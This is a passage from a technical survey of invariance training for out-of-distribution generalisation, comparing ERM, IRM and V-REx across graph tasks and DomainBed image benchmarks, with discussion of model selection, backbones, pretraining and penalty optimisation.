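OOD accuracy can also fail to reveal that a model has become too invariant. Dong and Qin (2026) studied this in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, using a task where the right answer is always known. The network is given a graph with weighted edges and must mark the edges of the minimum spanning tree, the set of edges that connects all the nodes at the lowest total weight.

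Attaching a new subgraph through a single edge should leave the marks on the original edges unchanged, because the new edge lies on no cycle. Attaching it through two edges creates a cycle, and if the heaviest edge on that cycle is an original one, it drops out of the tree. For example, an edge of weight 8 may be the lightest link between two halves of the graph until the new subgraph adds a detour whose edges all weigh less. Dong and Qin also changed the answer without attaching anything, by making an unused edge light enough to enter the tree.

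The experiment compares ERM with an invariance objective on a graph transformer and a message-passing network. The invariance objective trains on graphs with and without single-edge attachments and adds a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for differences between the two predictions on the original edges. Like DIR, it teaches a network to disregard attached material, but it isn't IRM or V-REx. The table averages three training runs on 16-node graphs with 16-node attachments. An unwanted change is a changed prediction after a single-edge attachment, and the last two columns give the share of cases where the network responded to a real change in the answer.

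| Backbone | Training | Unwanted changes | Response to two-edge attachments | Response to weight edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | ERM | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Transformer | Invariance, $\lambda=0$ | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Transformer | Invariance, $\lambda=1$ | 0.74% | 72.6% | 99.6% |
| Transformer | Invariance, $\lambda=10$ | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Message passing | ERM | 8.30% | 82.5% | 97.7% |
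| Message passing | Invariance, $\lambda=0$ | 9.17% | 78.9% | 98.1% |
| Message passing | Invariance, $\lambda=1$ | 7.29% | 75.1% | 97.8% |
| Message passing | Invariance, $\lambda=10$ | 7.26% | 64.4% | 95.1% |

At $\lambda=10$, the transformer makes 81% fewer unwanted changes than under ERM, but it also misses almost a third of the attachments that change the answer. This loss doesn't show up in its accuracy on unedited graphs or its response to weight edits, which both stay the same. The trade-off is worse for the message-passing network, which makes only 13% fewer unwanted changes while its response to two-edge attachments falls by 18 points. Two other invariance objectives have similar effects on the transformer.

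Every attachment in training left the answer unchanged, so a network could satisfy the objective by becoming less sensitive to attachments in general. Dong and Qin's results fit this explanation, although they didn't identify the mechanism inside the network. The two-edge attachments also have lighter connecting edges than the training attachments, which may account for part of the effect.

The task doesn't require this trade-off. Dong and Qin took the transformer trained with ERM and ran it separately on each block of the graph, meaning each piece that stays connected when any one node is removed. Unwanted changes fell to zero, while the response to two-edge attachments was 98.1% and the response to weight edits stayed at 99.5%. This works because whether an edge belongs to the spanning tree depends only on the edge's own block, and most prediction tasks have no comparable property.

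## Image benchmarks: equal tuning and stronger backbones

GOOD's larger searches changed the ranking of the methods on the same graph data. Image research had run into a similar problem earlier, because each paper tended to use its own datasets, network and way of picking the final model. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who had both helped write the original IRM paper, introduced DomainBed to keep all three the same for every method. Krueger and colleagues tested V-REx on this suite. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 14 methods, including IRM and V-REx, and found that ERM did about as well as any of them when it was tuned with equal effort.

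### How DomainBed compares methods

DomainBed has seven datasets, each divided into environments. Two are artificial: Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, where the environments differ in the angle of the digits. The other five contain photographs and drawings:

| Dataset | Environments | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four older photograph collections | 10,729 | 5 |
| PACS | Photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 9,991 | 7 |
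| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product images, everyday photographs | 15,588 | 65 |
| TerraIncognita | Wildlife cameras at four locations | 24,788 | 10 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photographs to quick drawings | 586,575 | 345 |

The procedure is the same for every method:

1. Hide one environment for testing and train on the others. Repeat this with each environment hidden in turn, and average the results.
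2. For each method and each hidden environment, draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and train a model with each.
3. Pick one of the 20 models with a selection rule fixed in advance.
4. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices, and report the mean and its standard error.

Each environment is split 80 to 20. The larger part is used for training or final testing, and the smaller part for choosing settings. On the five datasets in the table, every method starts from ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The two MNIST datasets use a smaller network. The full study required training 58,000 models.

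A method with a penalty can fall back on ERM in this procedure, because it behaves almost exactly like ERM when the penalty weight is close to zero. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give this as the reason most of the methods could match ERM. Matching ERM is therefore weak evidence that a penalty helps.

### Three rules for picking a model

In ordinary machine learning, validation data come from the same distribution as the test data, so the model that does best on one is usually close to the best on the other. This no longer holds when the test environment is hidden, so choosing validation data means making an assumption about that environment. DomainBed reports results under three model-selection rules.

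Training-environment validation pools the smaller, held-out part of each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. This makes sense if the test environment resembles the training ones.

Leave-one-environment-out validation trains several models with the same settings, each without one of the training environments, and scores each model on the environment left out of its training. The experimenter then retrains on all the training environments, using the settings with the best average score. This method assumes that the training and test environments are drawn from one larger population of environments.

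Test-environment validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider this a valid benchmarking method, because a user facing an unknown environment has no such data. They limit the advantage by considering only the final state of each of the 20 models, which rules out early stopping. Spurious-Motif's validation set lacks the training set's bias, so selecting models on it is closer to this rule than to the other two.

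The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent for ERM, IRM and V-REx, in that order:

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST | TerraIncognita | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-environment validation | 51.5 / 52.0 / 51.8 | 46.1 / 47.6 / 46.4 | 66.6 / 65.4 / 65.6 |
| Leave-one-environment-out | 36.7 / 40.3 / 36.9 | 41.4 / 41.2 / 37.3 | 63.2 / 62.0 / 60.6 |
| Test-environment validation | 57.8 / 67.7 / 67.0 | 53.0 / 50.5 / 51.4 | 68.7 / 66.9 / 68.2 |

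Changing the rule moves ERM's overall average by up to 5.5 points, while the three methods never differ by more than 2.6 points under the same rule. On TerraIncognita, ERM's score moves by up to 11.6 points, and IRM beats ERM by 1.5 points under the first rule but trails it by 2.5 under the third. On Colored MNIST, IRM's lead over ERM grows from 0.5 points under the first rule to 9.9 under the third.

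Researchers can report a large gain without having a better method if they tune their own method on test data but take the ERM figure from a paper where ERM was not tuned that way. On Colored MNIST, IRM with test-environment validation beats ERM with training-environment validation by 16.2 points, but 6.3 of those points come from the difference in validation alone.

Using even limited information from the test data to select a model can improve accuracy as much as a new method does. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, compared test-environment selection with ordinary validation on two large image datasets, DomainNet and NICO++. Test-environment selection raised average accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points, depending on the dataset and the environments. This advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when one model had to serve three test environments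 at once, so Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model in several environments. They also point out that DomainBed can't fully prevent test data from influencing model selection, because researchers can use what they know about the test data to choose the range of settings to search.

### Why Colored MNIST is so sensitive to the rule

Colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time in the three environments of Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues always tested on the third. DomainBed hides each one in turn, so in two cases out of three the reversed environment is part of the training data. With training environments of equal size, the best classifier on the pooled data can be worked out without training anything:

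| Colour matches label in hidden environment | Colour matches label in pooled training data | Best pooled classifier follows | Its accuracy in hidden environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45% | Shape | 75% |
| 80% | 50% | Shape | 75% |
| 10% | 85% | Colour | 10% |

The three accuracies average 53.3%, close to the 51.5% that ERM scored. The average is near chance for a two-class task because it combines two good accuracies with one very low one. ERM already does well in the first two cases because colour is nearly useless in the pooled data, so only the third leaves an invariance method much room for improvement.

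In that third case, training-environment validation uses images on which colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%. If one of IRM's 20 models had learned to ignore colour, this rule would reject it in favour of one that relied on colour. Of the 14 methods, 13 score between 51.4% and 52.1% under this rule. These scores are very weak evidence of whether the methods can learn an invariant predictor, because the rule would discard one.

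Leave-one-environment-out validation fails for a different reason: Colored MNIST has only two training environments, so leaving one out means training on just one. The variance of the losses across environments is then zero, which makes V-REx the same as ERM. IRMv1 still has a penalty, but no second environment to compare with.

Colour predicts the label better than shape does in every environment, but its direction is reversed in the third. When the 80% environment is hidden, a model that learns colour in the 90% environment is right only 10% of the time in the reversed one, and vice versa. A model that has learned nothing scores 50%, so the rule gives higher scores to settings under which the network barely learns. The same is true when the 90% environment is hidden. If the chosen models guess in these two cases and rely on colour when the reversed environment is hidden, the average is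 $(50+50+10)/3=36.7\%$, which is what ERM scored.

With test-environment validation, IRM and V-REx do outperform ERM. If both IRM and ERM reach 75% in the two easier environments, their averages imply about 53% for IRM and 23% for ERM in the environment where colour is reversed. So the search did produce models that rely less on colour, and the penalties helped. But selecting those models required labelled images from the reversed environment. As with Spurious-Motif's unbiased validation graphs, the experimenter could instead add these images to the training data, and the table above shows that ERM would then learn shape without a penalty.

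### What the averages hide

Under training-environment validation, IRM's overall average is 1.2 points below ERM's and V-REx's is 1.0 below. Nearly all of this gap comes from DomainNet, where ERM scores 40.9%, IRM 33.9% and V-REx 33.6%. Over the other six datasets, the three averages are within 0.4 points of one another. IRM and V-REx could copy ERM by using a tiny penalty weight, so a seven-point loss suggests that the hyperparameter search often missed such settings. The DomainNet standard errors, nearly 3 points for IRM and V-REx but 0.1 for ERM, fit this explanation. However, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 trials did not significantly improve their results.

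In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's table, neither IRM nor V-REx beats ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. Their best-known conclusion is that this is true of every method, but CORAL, the covariance-matching method, scores 65.0% under leave-one-environment-out validation, 1.8 points above ERM. The conclusion holds for every method under the other two rules. They also report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant at the 5% level.

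The ranking of IRM and ERM is less stable than ERM's small standard errors suggest. In an earlier version of the same study, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared nine methods, not including V-REx. Under test-environment validation, IRM averaged 69.2% and ERM 68.9%. The conference version used the same datasets and the same kind of search, but IRM's average fell to 66.9%, below ERM's, which hardly changed. About half of IRM's fall came from DomainNet, where its accuracy dropped from 36.0% to 28.0%.

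V-REx's ranking against ERM on PACS also changed. Krueger and colleagues took their ERM figures from the first edition, and their table showed a 0.1-point win for V-REx. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran both methods, V-REx was 0.6 points behind. Both differences are too small to mean much.

A more basic limitation is the type of shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably not how an image relates to its label. For example, a sketch and a photograph of a dog are both labeled "dog". This is close to pure covariate shift, under which IRM doesn't need to discard any feature. DomainBed is therefore a poor test of whether these methods remove a spurious correlation, although it is a fair test of whether they help with new styles and locations.

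TerraIncognita is a partial exception. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (Chen and Seghouane, 2026) lists the smallest and largest class at each of the four locations. Opossums make up 4,500 of the 9,767 images at one location, and raccoons make up 2,552 of the 4,879 at another, so a network could use the scenery at a training location as a clue to the animal. But that scenery is missing at a new location, whereas the colours in Colored MNIST reappear with different labels, so the shortcut may do less damage in TerraIncognita.

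Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that a negative result such as "this method does not beat ERM" holds only for a particular experimental setting, and they leave readers to decide whether theirs is relevant. They also question whether some of the tasks are reasonable, since someone who wants to classify cartoons would do better to label a few cartoons than to rely on a network trained on photographs.

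### A baseline that keeps moving

A gain over ERM also depends on how good the ERM model is. In *ERM++*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023) argue that DomainBed tuned settings such as the learning rate, batch size and dropout but left out others that matter. Their improved version of ERM makes three changes but keeps the same loss function.

The first is training length. DomainBed trains every model for a fixed number of steps, and Teterwak and colleagues found that accuracy on the training environments was often still rising at the end. ERM++ trains until validation accuracy stops improving, then divides the learning rate by ten and continues. It does this twice and stops at the third plateau. It then trains again from the start for the same length, with the validation images added to the training data.

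The second is the initial weights. ResNet-50 usually starts from an old set of ImageNet weights, but ERM++ uses weights trained with AugMix, a recipe that distorts and mixes images more aggressively.

The third is regularisation, which here means keeping the network from fitting the training environments too closely. ERM++ first trains only the new classifier for a few hundred steps, with the backbone frozen, because a randomly initialised classifier would send large, noisy gradients into the pretrained features. It also averages the network's weights over training, which keeps the result closer to the starting point because the average includes early weights.

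The next table compares the accuracies, in per cent, of ResNet-50 models trained with ERM and selected without using the test environment. The third row is the baseline that Teterwak and colleagues list for comparison with ERM++.

| Source of the ERM result | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, first version | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 |
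| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, conference version | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |
| Teterwak and colleagues, baseline | 77.3 | 84.2 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 |
| Chen and Seghouane | 74.5 | 84.1 | 67.1 | 49.0 | not tested |
| ERM++ | 78.0 | 89.8 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 50.8 |

The four ordinary versions of ERM differ by 1.1 to 3.1 points on each dataset. In DomainBed's conference version, the largest gain over ERM on these five datasets under training-environment validation is 1.5 points for IRM and 0.8 for V-REx. Using a different ERM figure for comparison could make either gain appear or disappear.

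ERM++ raises the five-dataset average from 64.2% to 68.9%. The improvement is largest on OfficeHome and DomainNet, at about seven points each, and smallest on VLCS, at 0.7 points. No method in DomainBed's results comes close to this gain on these datasets. ERM++ does not use environment labels in its loss.

Teterwak and colleagues then added three existing methods to both versions of ERM. SWAD averages network weights within one training run, and DIWA averages them across several runs. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network.

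| Added method | Gain on ordinary ERM | Gain on ERM++ |
|---|---|---|
| SWAD | +2.7 points | +0.3 |
| DIWA | +3.8 points | +0.4 |
| MIRO | +1.7 points | +0.5 |

The SWAD comparison uses a version of ERM++ without the second round of training. Each method's gain shrinks by more than two thirds. ERM++ already averages weights and protects the pretrained features, so the added methods mostly duplicate what it does. Teterwak and colleagues didn't include IRM or V-REx. The penalties in those two methods work differently, and we can't assume that the gains from them would shrink in the same way.

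### Reproducing published gains

Chen and Seghouane's ERM results come from a larger exercise. They wanted to test their own method, CPCNet, which looks for directions of variation that the features share across environments, and they retrained 13 other methods, including ERM, with one common training procedure. Two of these, IB-ERM and IB-IRM, add the information-bottleneck penalty described earlier to ERM and to IRM. On TerraIncognita, the published and reproduced accuracies were:

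| Method | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 46.1% ± 1.8 | 49.0% ± 0.8 |
| IB-ERM | 56.4% ± 2.1 | 50.3% ± 0.7 |
| IB-IRM | 54.1% ± 2.0 | 42.8% ± 1.1 |

In the published results, IB-ERM beats ERM by 10.3 points and IB-IRM beats it by 8.0. In the reproduction, IB-ERM beats ERM by only 1.3 points and IB-IRM trails it by 6.2, because ERM scored higher than in the published results and both other methods scored lower.

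This doesn't prove that the original results were wrong. The published ERM figure uses training-environment validation. Under test-environment validation, ERM scored 53.0% on this dataset in DomainBed, so if the two bottleneck results relied on test data, the fair gains would be 3.4 and 1.1 points. In the reproduction, Chen and Seghouane used shared training settings instead of a separate search for each method, which probably puts methods with one or two penalties to balance at a disadvantage to ERM.

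CORAL also did badly, although it had the highest average in DomainBed under the first rule. Averaged over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, CORAL scored 70.3% and ERM 68.9% in DomainBed, while Chen and Seghouane got 66.9% for CORAL and 68.7% for ERM. The two ERM averages are within 0.2 points of each other only because differences on individual datasets cancel. Chen and Seghouane's ERM result was three points lower than DomainBed's on VLCS and three points higher on TerraIncognita.

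Their tables appear to contain a copying error. For a method called ARM, the rows labelled as published and reproduced are identical in every entry for OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, but DomainBed's own figures for ARM are different. This doesn't affect the bottleneck results.

RSC, a method that suppresses the features a network relies on most, is a similar case in DomainBed. Its published accuracy on PACS was 87.8%, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 85.2% when they ran it with the same type of network, slightly less than the 85.5% they got with ERM.

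### Changing the network

Many earlier papers used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, so some of ERM's success in DomainBed came from the larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured this by training ERM with both. The table sets the result beside IRM and V-REx on ResNet-50, all under training-environment validation:

| Dataset | ERM, ResNet-18 | ERM, ResNet-50 | IRM, ResNet-50 | V-REx, ResNet-50 |
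|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 75.8% | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| PACS | 79.1% | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| OfficeHome | 60.0% | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| TerraIncognita | 40.0% | 46.1% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 35.3% | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Average | 58.0% | 63.3% | 61.6% | 61.9% |

The larger network adds 5.3 points on average. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 3.7 points, but their averages evidently include the two MNIST datasets, where the network stayed the same. On DomainNet, IRM and V-REx with the larger network do worse than ERM with the smaller one.

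They suggest that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in a new environment depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. If so, comparing a new method on ResNet-50 with older results on ResNet-18 mostly measures the difference between the networks. The experiment can't show whether IRM's or V-REx's gain over ERM changes with the network, because only ERM was trained on both.

Chen and Seghouane held their method fixed and changed the network more radically. DeiT is a transformer for images, available in small (S) and base (B) sizes. VMamba reads an image as a sequence of patches and carries a running summary from one patch to the next; its smallest size is called tiny (T). With CPCNet as the training method, OOD accuracy was:

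| Backbone | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.5% | 75.9% | 69.3% | 47.4% | 69.5% |
| DeiT-S | 85.4% | 78.4% | 72.8% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| DeiT-B | 89.6% | 79.8% | 77.1% | 44.6% | 72.8% |
| VMamba-T | 89.6% | 79.1% | 70.2% | 54.1% | 73.3% |
| VMamba-B | 91.2% | 79.6% | 78.1% | 57.7% | 76.6% |

Switching from ResNet-50 to VMamba-B adds 7.1 points on average, while replacing ERM with CPCNet on ResNet-50 adds 0.8. Which network is better also depends on the dataset. DeiT-B scores almost eight points higher than ResNet-50 on OfficeHome but almost three points lower on TerraIncognita. The newer networks trained for twice as many steps with a different optimiser, so the architecture isn't the only difference. Chen and Seghouane did not report ERM results on the newer networks, so CPCNet's gain on them is unknown.

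Teterwak and colleagues' results allow that comparison for one method, MIRO. It raises ERM's five-dataset average by 1.7 points on ResNet-50 (from 64.2% to 65.9%) and by 12.6 points on the image transformer ViT-B (from 61.1% to 73.7%).

The reason seems to be that ordinary ERM works badly with ViT-B. It scores lower than with ResNet-50 on four of the five datasets, and on TerraIncognita it falls from 47.8% to 35.3%. Fine-tuning probably damages useful features that the transformer learned in pretraining, which MIRO is designed to preserve. ERM++ reaches 78.6% on ViT-B without MIRO, so a 12.6-point gain over ordinary ERM reflects the weak baseline more than the benefit of MIRO alone. But part of the ERM++ result comes from its starting weights. It uses DINOv2, which was trained on unlabeled images, while earlier work on ViT-B mostly started from CLIP, which was trained on images paired with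 text. The comparison on ViT-B includes neither IRM nor V-REx.

### What pretraining may already contain

A backbone's weights matter as much as its architecture. Yu and colleagues trained models with ERM on OfficeHome from several sets of starting weights. They either updated the whole network or froze the backbone and trained only the last layer. Supervised pretraining used ImageNet's images and labels, while MoCo and SimCLR used images alone, roughly by training the network to recognise altered copies of the same picture.

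| Backbone | Pretraining | Last layer only | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Supervised | 62.3% | 58.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Supervised | 67.9% | 65.5% |
| ResNet-50 | MoCo-v2 | 43.4% | 57.3% |
| ResNet-50 | SimCLR | 11.8% | 34.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Supervised | 74.1% | 73.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | MoCo-v3 | 61.0% | 68.0% |

When the whole network is trained, ResNet-50 scores between 34.2% and 65.5% depending on its pretraining. A paper that reports only "ResNet-50" therefore omits the pretraining, which can change the score by 31 points here.

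In the supervised rows, training the whole network does worse than training only the last layer, even though it gives the model more opportunity to learn from the training environments. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that ImageNet already contains much of what the test requires. A model tested on photographs has seen thousands of labelled photographs before the experiment begins, so the hidden environment isn't really new.

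PACS supports this reading, because freezing the backbone lowers accuracy more in environments that resemble ImageNet less. When photographs are the hidden environment, the frozen backbone scores 97.7% and the fully trained network 97.4%. Freezing lowers accuracy by 14 points on art paintings, 27 on cartoons and 31 on sketches. Yu and colleagues measured how far each style is from ImageNet with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two sets of images. The distances increase in the same order, from 128 for art to 149 for cartoons and 210 for sketches.

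The frozen backbone may also have succeeded because fine-tuning can damage general features, as Teterwak and colleagues argue. This damage could happen even if ImageNet contained nothing like the test images. The two explanations are hard to separate, since features learned from similar images are also the ones most worth preserving.

Yu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on backbones pretrained without labels, or not pretrained at all, because the frozen backbone then no longer performs best. This evidence is weaker than it seems. SimCLR's features give only 11.8% with a new last layer, so they may be hard for a linear classifier to use. A frozen backbone would then do worse whether or not the pretraining images resembled the test images. The MoCo networks were also trained on ImageNet's photographs, though without the labels.

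Every method in DomainBed starts from the same weights, but overlap with ImageNet still gives an advantage to methods that preserve pretrained features. Preserving those features is a good strategy for someone who needs an accurate classifier, but it has little to do with comparing environments. The advantage therefore makes the benchmark a worse test of IRM and V-REx, which are supposed to learn from the differences between training environments. When Yu and colleagues re-ran ten methods with label-free pretraining or no pretraining, the ranking changed.

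## Why the gain changes with the backbone and the tuning

DIR's gain over ERM at the strongest bias in Spurious-Motif disappeared when GIN replaced the Local Extremum GNN. A better network could change the gain in either direction. The gain should grow if the weaker network lacks the stable feature, and shrink if the better network already uses that feature under ERM.

### A backbone without the stable feature

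An invariance penalty can only select from the information in a network's features. If those features describe the base of a graph but not its motif, the only invariant predictor is one that ignores them. A strong penalty then reduces a classifier that relied on the base to guessing.

Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, developed a way to check for this. They compare four error rates:

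1. The network's error in the training environments.
2. The lowest test-environment error that any linear classifier could reach on the network's features.
3. The test-environment error of one linear classifier fitted to the training and test environments together.
4. The network's actual error in the test environments.

A large increase from 1 to 2 means the features lack information needed in the test environments. An increase from 2 to 3 means the features contain that information, but no single classifier suits all environments. An increase from 3 to 4 means a suitable classifier exists, but training didn't find it. The method needs labels from the test environments, so it can diagnose a failure but can't help a user avoid one.

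In Camelyon17, the task is to detect tumours in tissue images, and each hospital is an environment. For the methods that did well, missing information was the largest part of the error on unseen hospitals. ERM trained from random weights had a 28.7% error on the test hospital. With frozen features from a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, ERM's error was 21 points lower, at 7.7%, and IRM did not reduce it further, with an error of 8.1%. The architecture also changed from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, so pretraining may not explain the whole drop.

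On Spurious-Motif, this explanation only partly fits the Local Extremum GNN. ERM did badly there even on balanced data, but GSAT did better with the same network at the strongest bias, so the network can represent more of the motif than it learned with ERM. A direct test would freeze the ERM-trained features and retrain only the classifier on graphs with random bases. If accuracy rose far above ERM's, the features would already contain the motif and the explanation would be wrong.

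### A backbone that leaves little to gain

A method's gain over ERM can't exceed the gap between ERM's result and the best result the backbone allows. Galstyan and colleagues estimate that the best linear classifier on the frozen Camelyon17 features has a 6.2% error on the test hospital. By that estimate, no objective for training a linear classifier on these features could beat ERM by more than about 1.5 points.

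In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets. They tested each model in several environments and recorded the difference between its best and worst accuracy. A large difference under ERM suggests that the model relies on the shortcut.

| Dataset | ERM's best minus worst accuracy | IRMv1's gain in average accuracy | V-REx's gain |
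|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-Object | 86.4 points | +23.3 | +22.3 |
| CIFAR-MNIST | 85.5 | +21.1 | +21.9 |
| CelebA, smiling with hair colour as the shortcut | 10.7 | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 12.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| PACS | 14.3 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The gains are large only where ERM fails badly in some environments. The backbone is the same in every row, so how much a method can improve on ERM depends on the data as well as the network.

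This explanation can account for a gain that shrinks to zero, but not for one that becomes a loss. GSAT lowered PNA's accuracy on Spurious-Motif at the strongest bias, even though PNA with ERM was 39 points below a perfect motif detector. Training PNA with ERM on balanced data would show how much of that gap the spurious correlation causes. If it scored about 62%, the correlation would have almost no effect for an invariance method to remove. A score of 90% would refute the explanation for this network.

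### Penalties that vanish when the network fits its data

Krueger and colleagues found that both penalties fade once a network has memorised its training data. This happens whichever features the network uses.

The gain from V-REx changes with the backbone and the tuning because its penalty, the variance of the losses across environments, is at most $\varepsilon^2/4$ when every environment's loss lies between 0 and $\varepsilon$. This bound holds for any non-negative loss, including squared loss and cross-entropy.

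For IRMv1 with squared loss, the slope in environment $e$ is

$$g^e=\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[(wf-Y)^2\big]\Big|_{w=1}=2\,\mathbb{E}_e\big[f(f-Y)\big],\qquad |g^e|\le 2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]}\,\sqrt{R^e}.$$

The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. As the loss $R^e$ goes to zero, the outputs approach the labels, so $\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$ stays finite and the slope goes to zero. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) write the zero-slope condition as $\mathbb{E}_e[fY]=\mathbb{E}_e[f^2]$. A perfect fit satisfies this condition because both sides equal $\mathbb{E}_e[Y^2]$.

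With cross-entropy and labels of +1 and −1, let $m=Yf$ be the margin, which is large when the network is confidently right. One example has the loss and slope

$$\ell=\ln(1+e^{-m}),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dw}\Big|_{w=1}=-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}.$$

Neither is exactly zero at a finite positive margin, but both fall almost exponentially:

| Margin | Probability given to the correct label | Loss | Size of slope | Squared slope |
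|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 0.0000002 |

The slope is largest at a margin of about 1.28. If every example has a margin of at least $M > 1.28$, the average slope is at most $M/(1+e^M)$ in size and the variance of the losses is at most $e^{-2M}/4$. At $M=10$ and a penalty weight of 10,000, the IRMv1 penalty adds at most about 0.002 to the objective, and the V-REx penalty less than 0.00001.

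On Colored MNIST, a network could predict from colour and memorise the training images whose colour suggests the wrong label. Its training penalties would then be close to zero, but it would still predict from colour in the test environment. Wider networks can memorise more easily, which may explain why nearly all the invariance methods became less accurate when Zhang, Sharma and colleagues increased the network's hidden width beyond the usual 390 units.

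Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, trained networks for 20,000 steps on Colored MNIST with 25% of the labels wrong. ERM memorised many of the wrong labels, while IRM and V-REx with strong penalties did not, even though memorising every training label would have minimised their objectives too.

Their analysis of the gradient helps to reconcile the two results. For a single example with label 1 and logit $\phi$, IRMv1 multiplies the ERM gradient by a factor that simplifies to

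$$\alpha(\phi)=1+2\lambda\,\phi\,\big(1-\sigma(\phi)\big)\big(\phi\,\sigma(\phi)-1\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. At $\lambda=100$, this factor is negative for logits between about 0.01 and 1.26, so training pushes the output back towards zero. Beyond 1.28 the factor exceeds 1, and the penalty makes the network fit the example faster. At a logit of 2 the factor is 37. A penalty that starts early can therefore stop a network from memorising, while one that starts after memorisation pushes it further in the same direction. Real training averages the slopes over an environment before squaring them, so other examples also affect the factor.

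V-REx resists memorisation by giving a negative weight to any environment whose loss is well below average, but not when the losses of all environments fall together.

Computing the penalties on held-out examples from the training environments tests for memorisation. Small penalties on the training examples and large ones on the held-out examples would support this explanation. A training loss far from zero when the method fails would refute it. If the network also predicts the held-out examples perfectly, its features are already invariant across the training environments and the penalty can't improve them. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, call this case a degeneracy of invariant training.

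### Penalties that are hard to optimise

Gradient descent may not reach a good solution even when the objective has one, and the penalty weight is one reason. Huh and Baidya point out that a squared penalty enforces its constraint exactly only as the weight grows without limit, which makes training unstable. A larger weight makes the objective steeper in the directions that violate the constraint, so the learning rate has to be lower, which slows progress on the ordinary loss. They instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second term whose coefficient accumulates the remaining violation during training, so a moderate weight of around 10 can be enough.

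The gain also depends on the network's weights when the penalty is introduced. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou trained nine penalised methods on Colored MNIST, introducing the penalty after 0 to 250 passes of ordinary ERM training. When training started with the penalty and random weights, all nine methods failed at all five penalty strengths. An initial ERM phase helped, but its best length varied between methods, and too long a phase could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The methods had these problems even though the researchers chose the penalty strength and stopping point using the test data.

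Chen, Huang and colleagues' earlier proof that ERM learns invariant and spurious features at the same time suggests why an ERM phase helps: it gives the penalty something to select from. Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou take this idea further with an algorithm nicknamed Bonsai, which builds a varied set of features before any penalty applies:

1. Train a model with ERM and divide the training examples into those it classifies correctly and those it gets wrong.
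2. Train a new model to minimise the larger of the losses on the two groups. The first model's shortcut works badly on the second group, so the new model has to find another pattern. Further rounds add more groups.
3. Train one network to reproduce the predictions of all these models, with a separate linear layer for each. Its features then have to support every pattern found.

They compared four starting points on Colored MNIST, always with the same small network:

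| Starting point | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 27.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| ERM-trained network | 27.3% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Bonsai features | 43.4% | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| Bonsai features, frozen | 35.6% | 69.9% | 69.9% |

IRMv1 beats ERM by 26.7 points when training starts from random weights, by 41.6 when it starts from an ERM-trained network, and by 34.3 when it uses frozen Bonsai features. The gain varies by about 15 points even though the architecture stays the same. For comparison, a network trained on images without colour scored 72.1%.

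On Camelyon17, the same features helped ERM as much as they helped the penalties. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs, with settings chosen on held-out images from the training hospitals:

| Features | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally, with an ERM phase before any penalty | 66.6% ± 9.8 | 68.6% ± 6.8 | 69.1% ± 8.1 |
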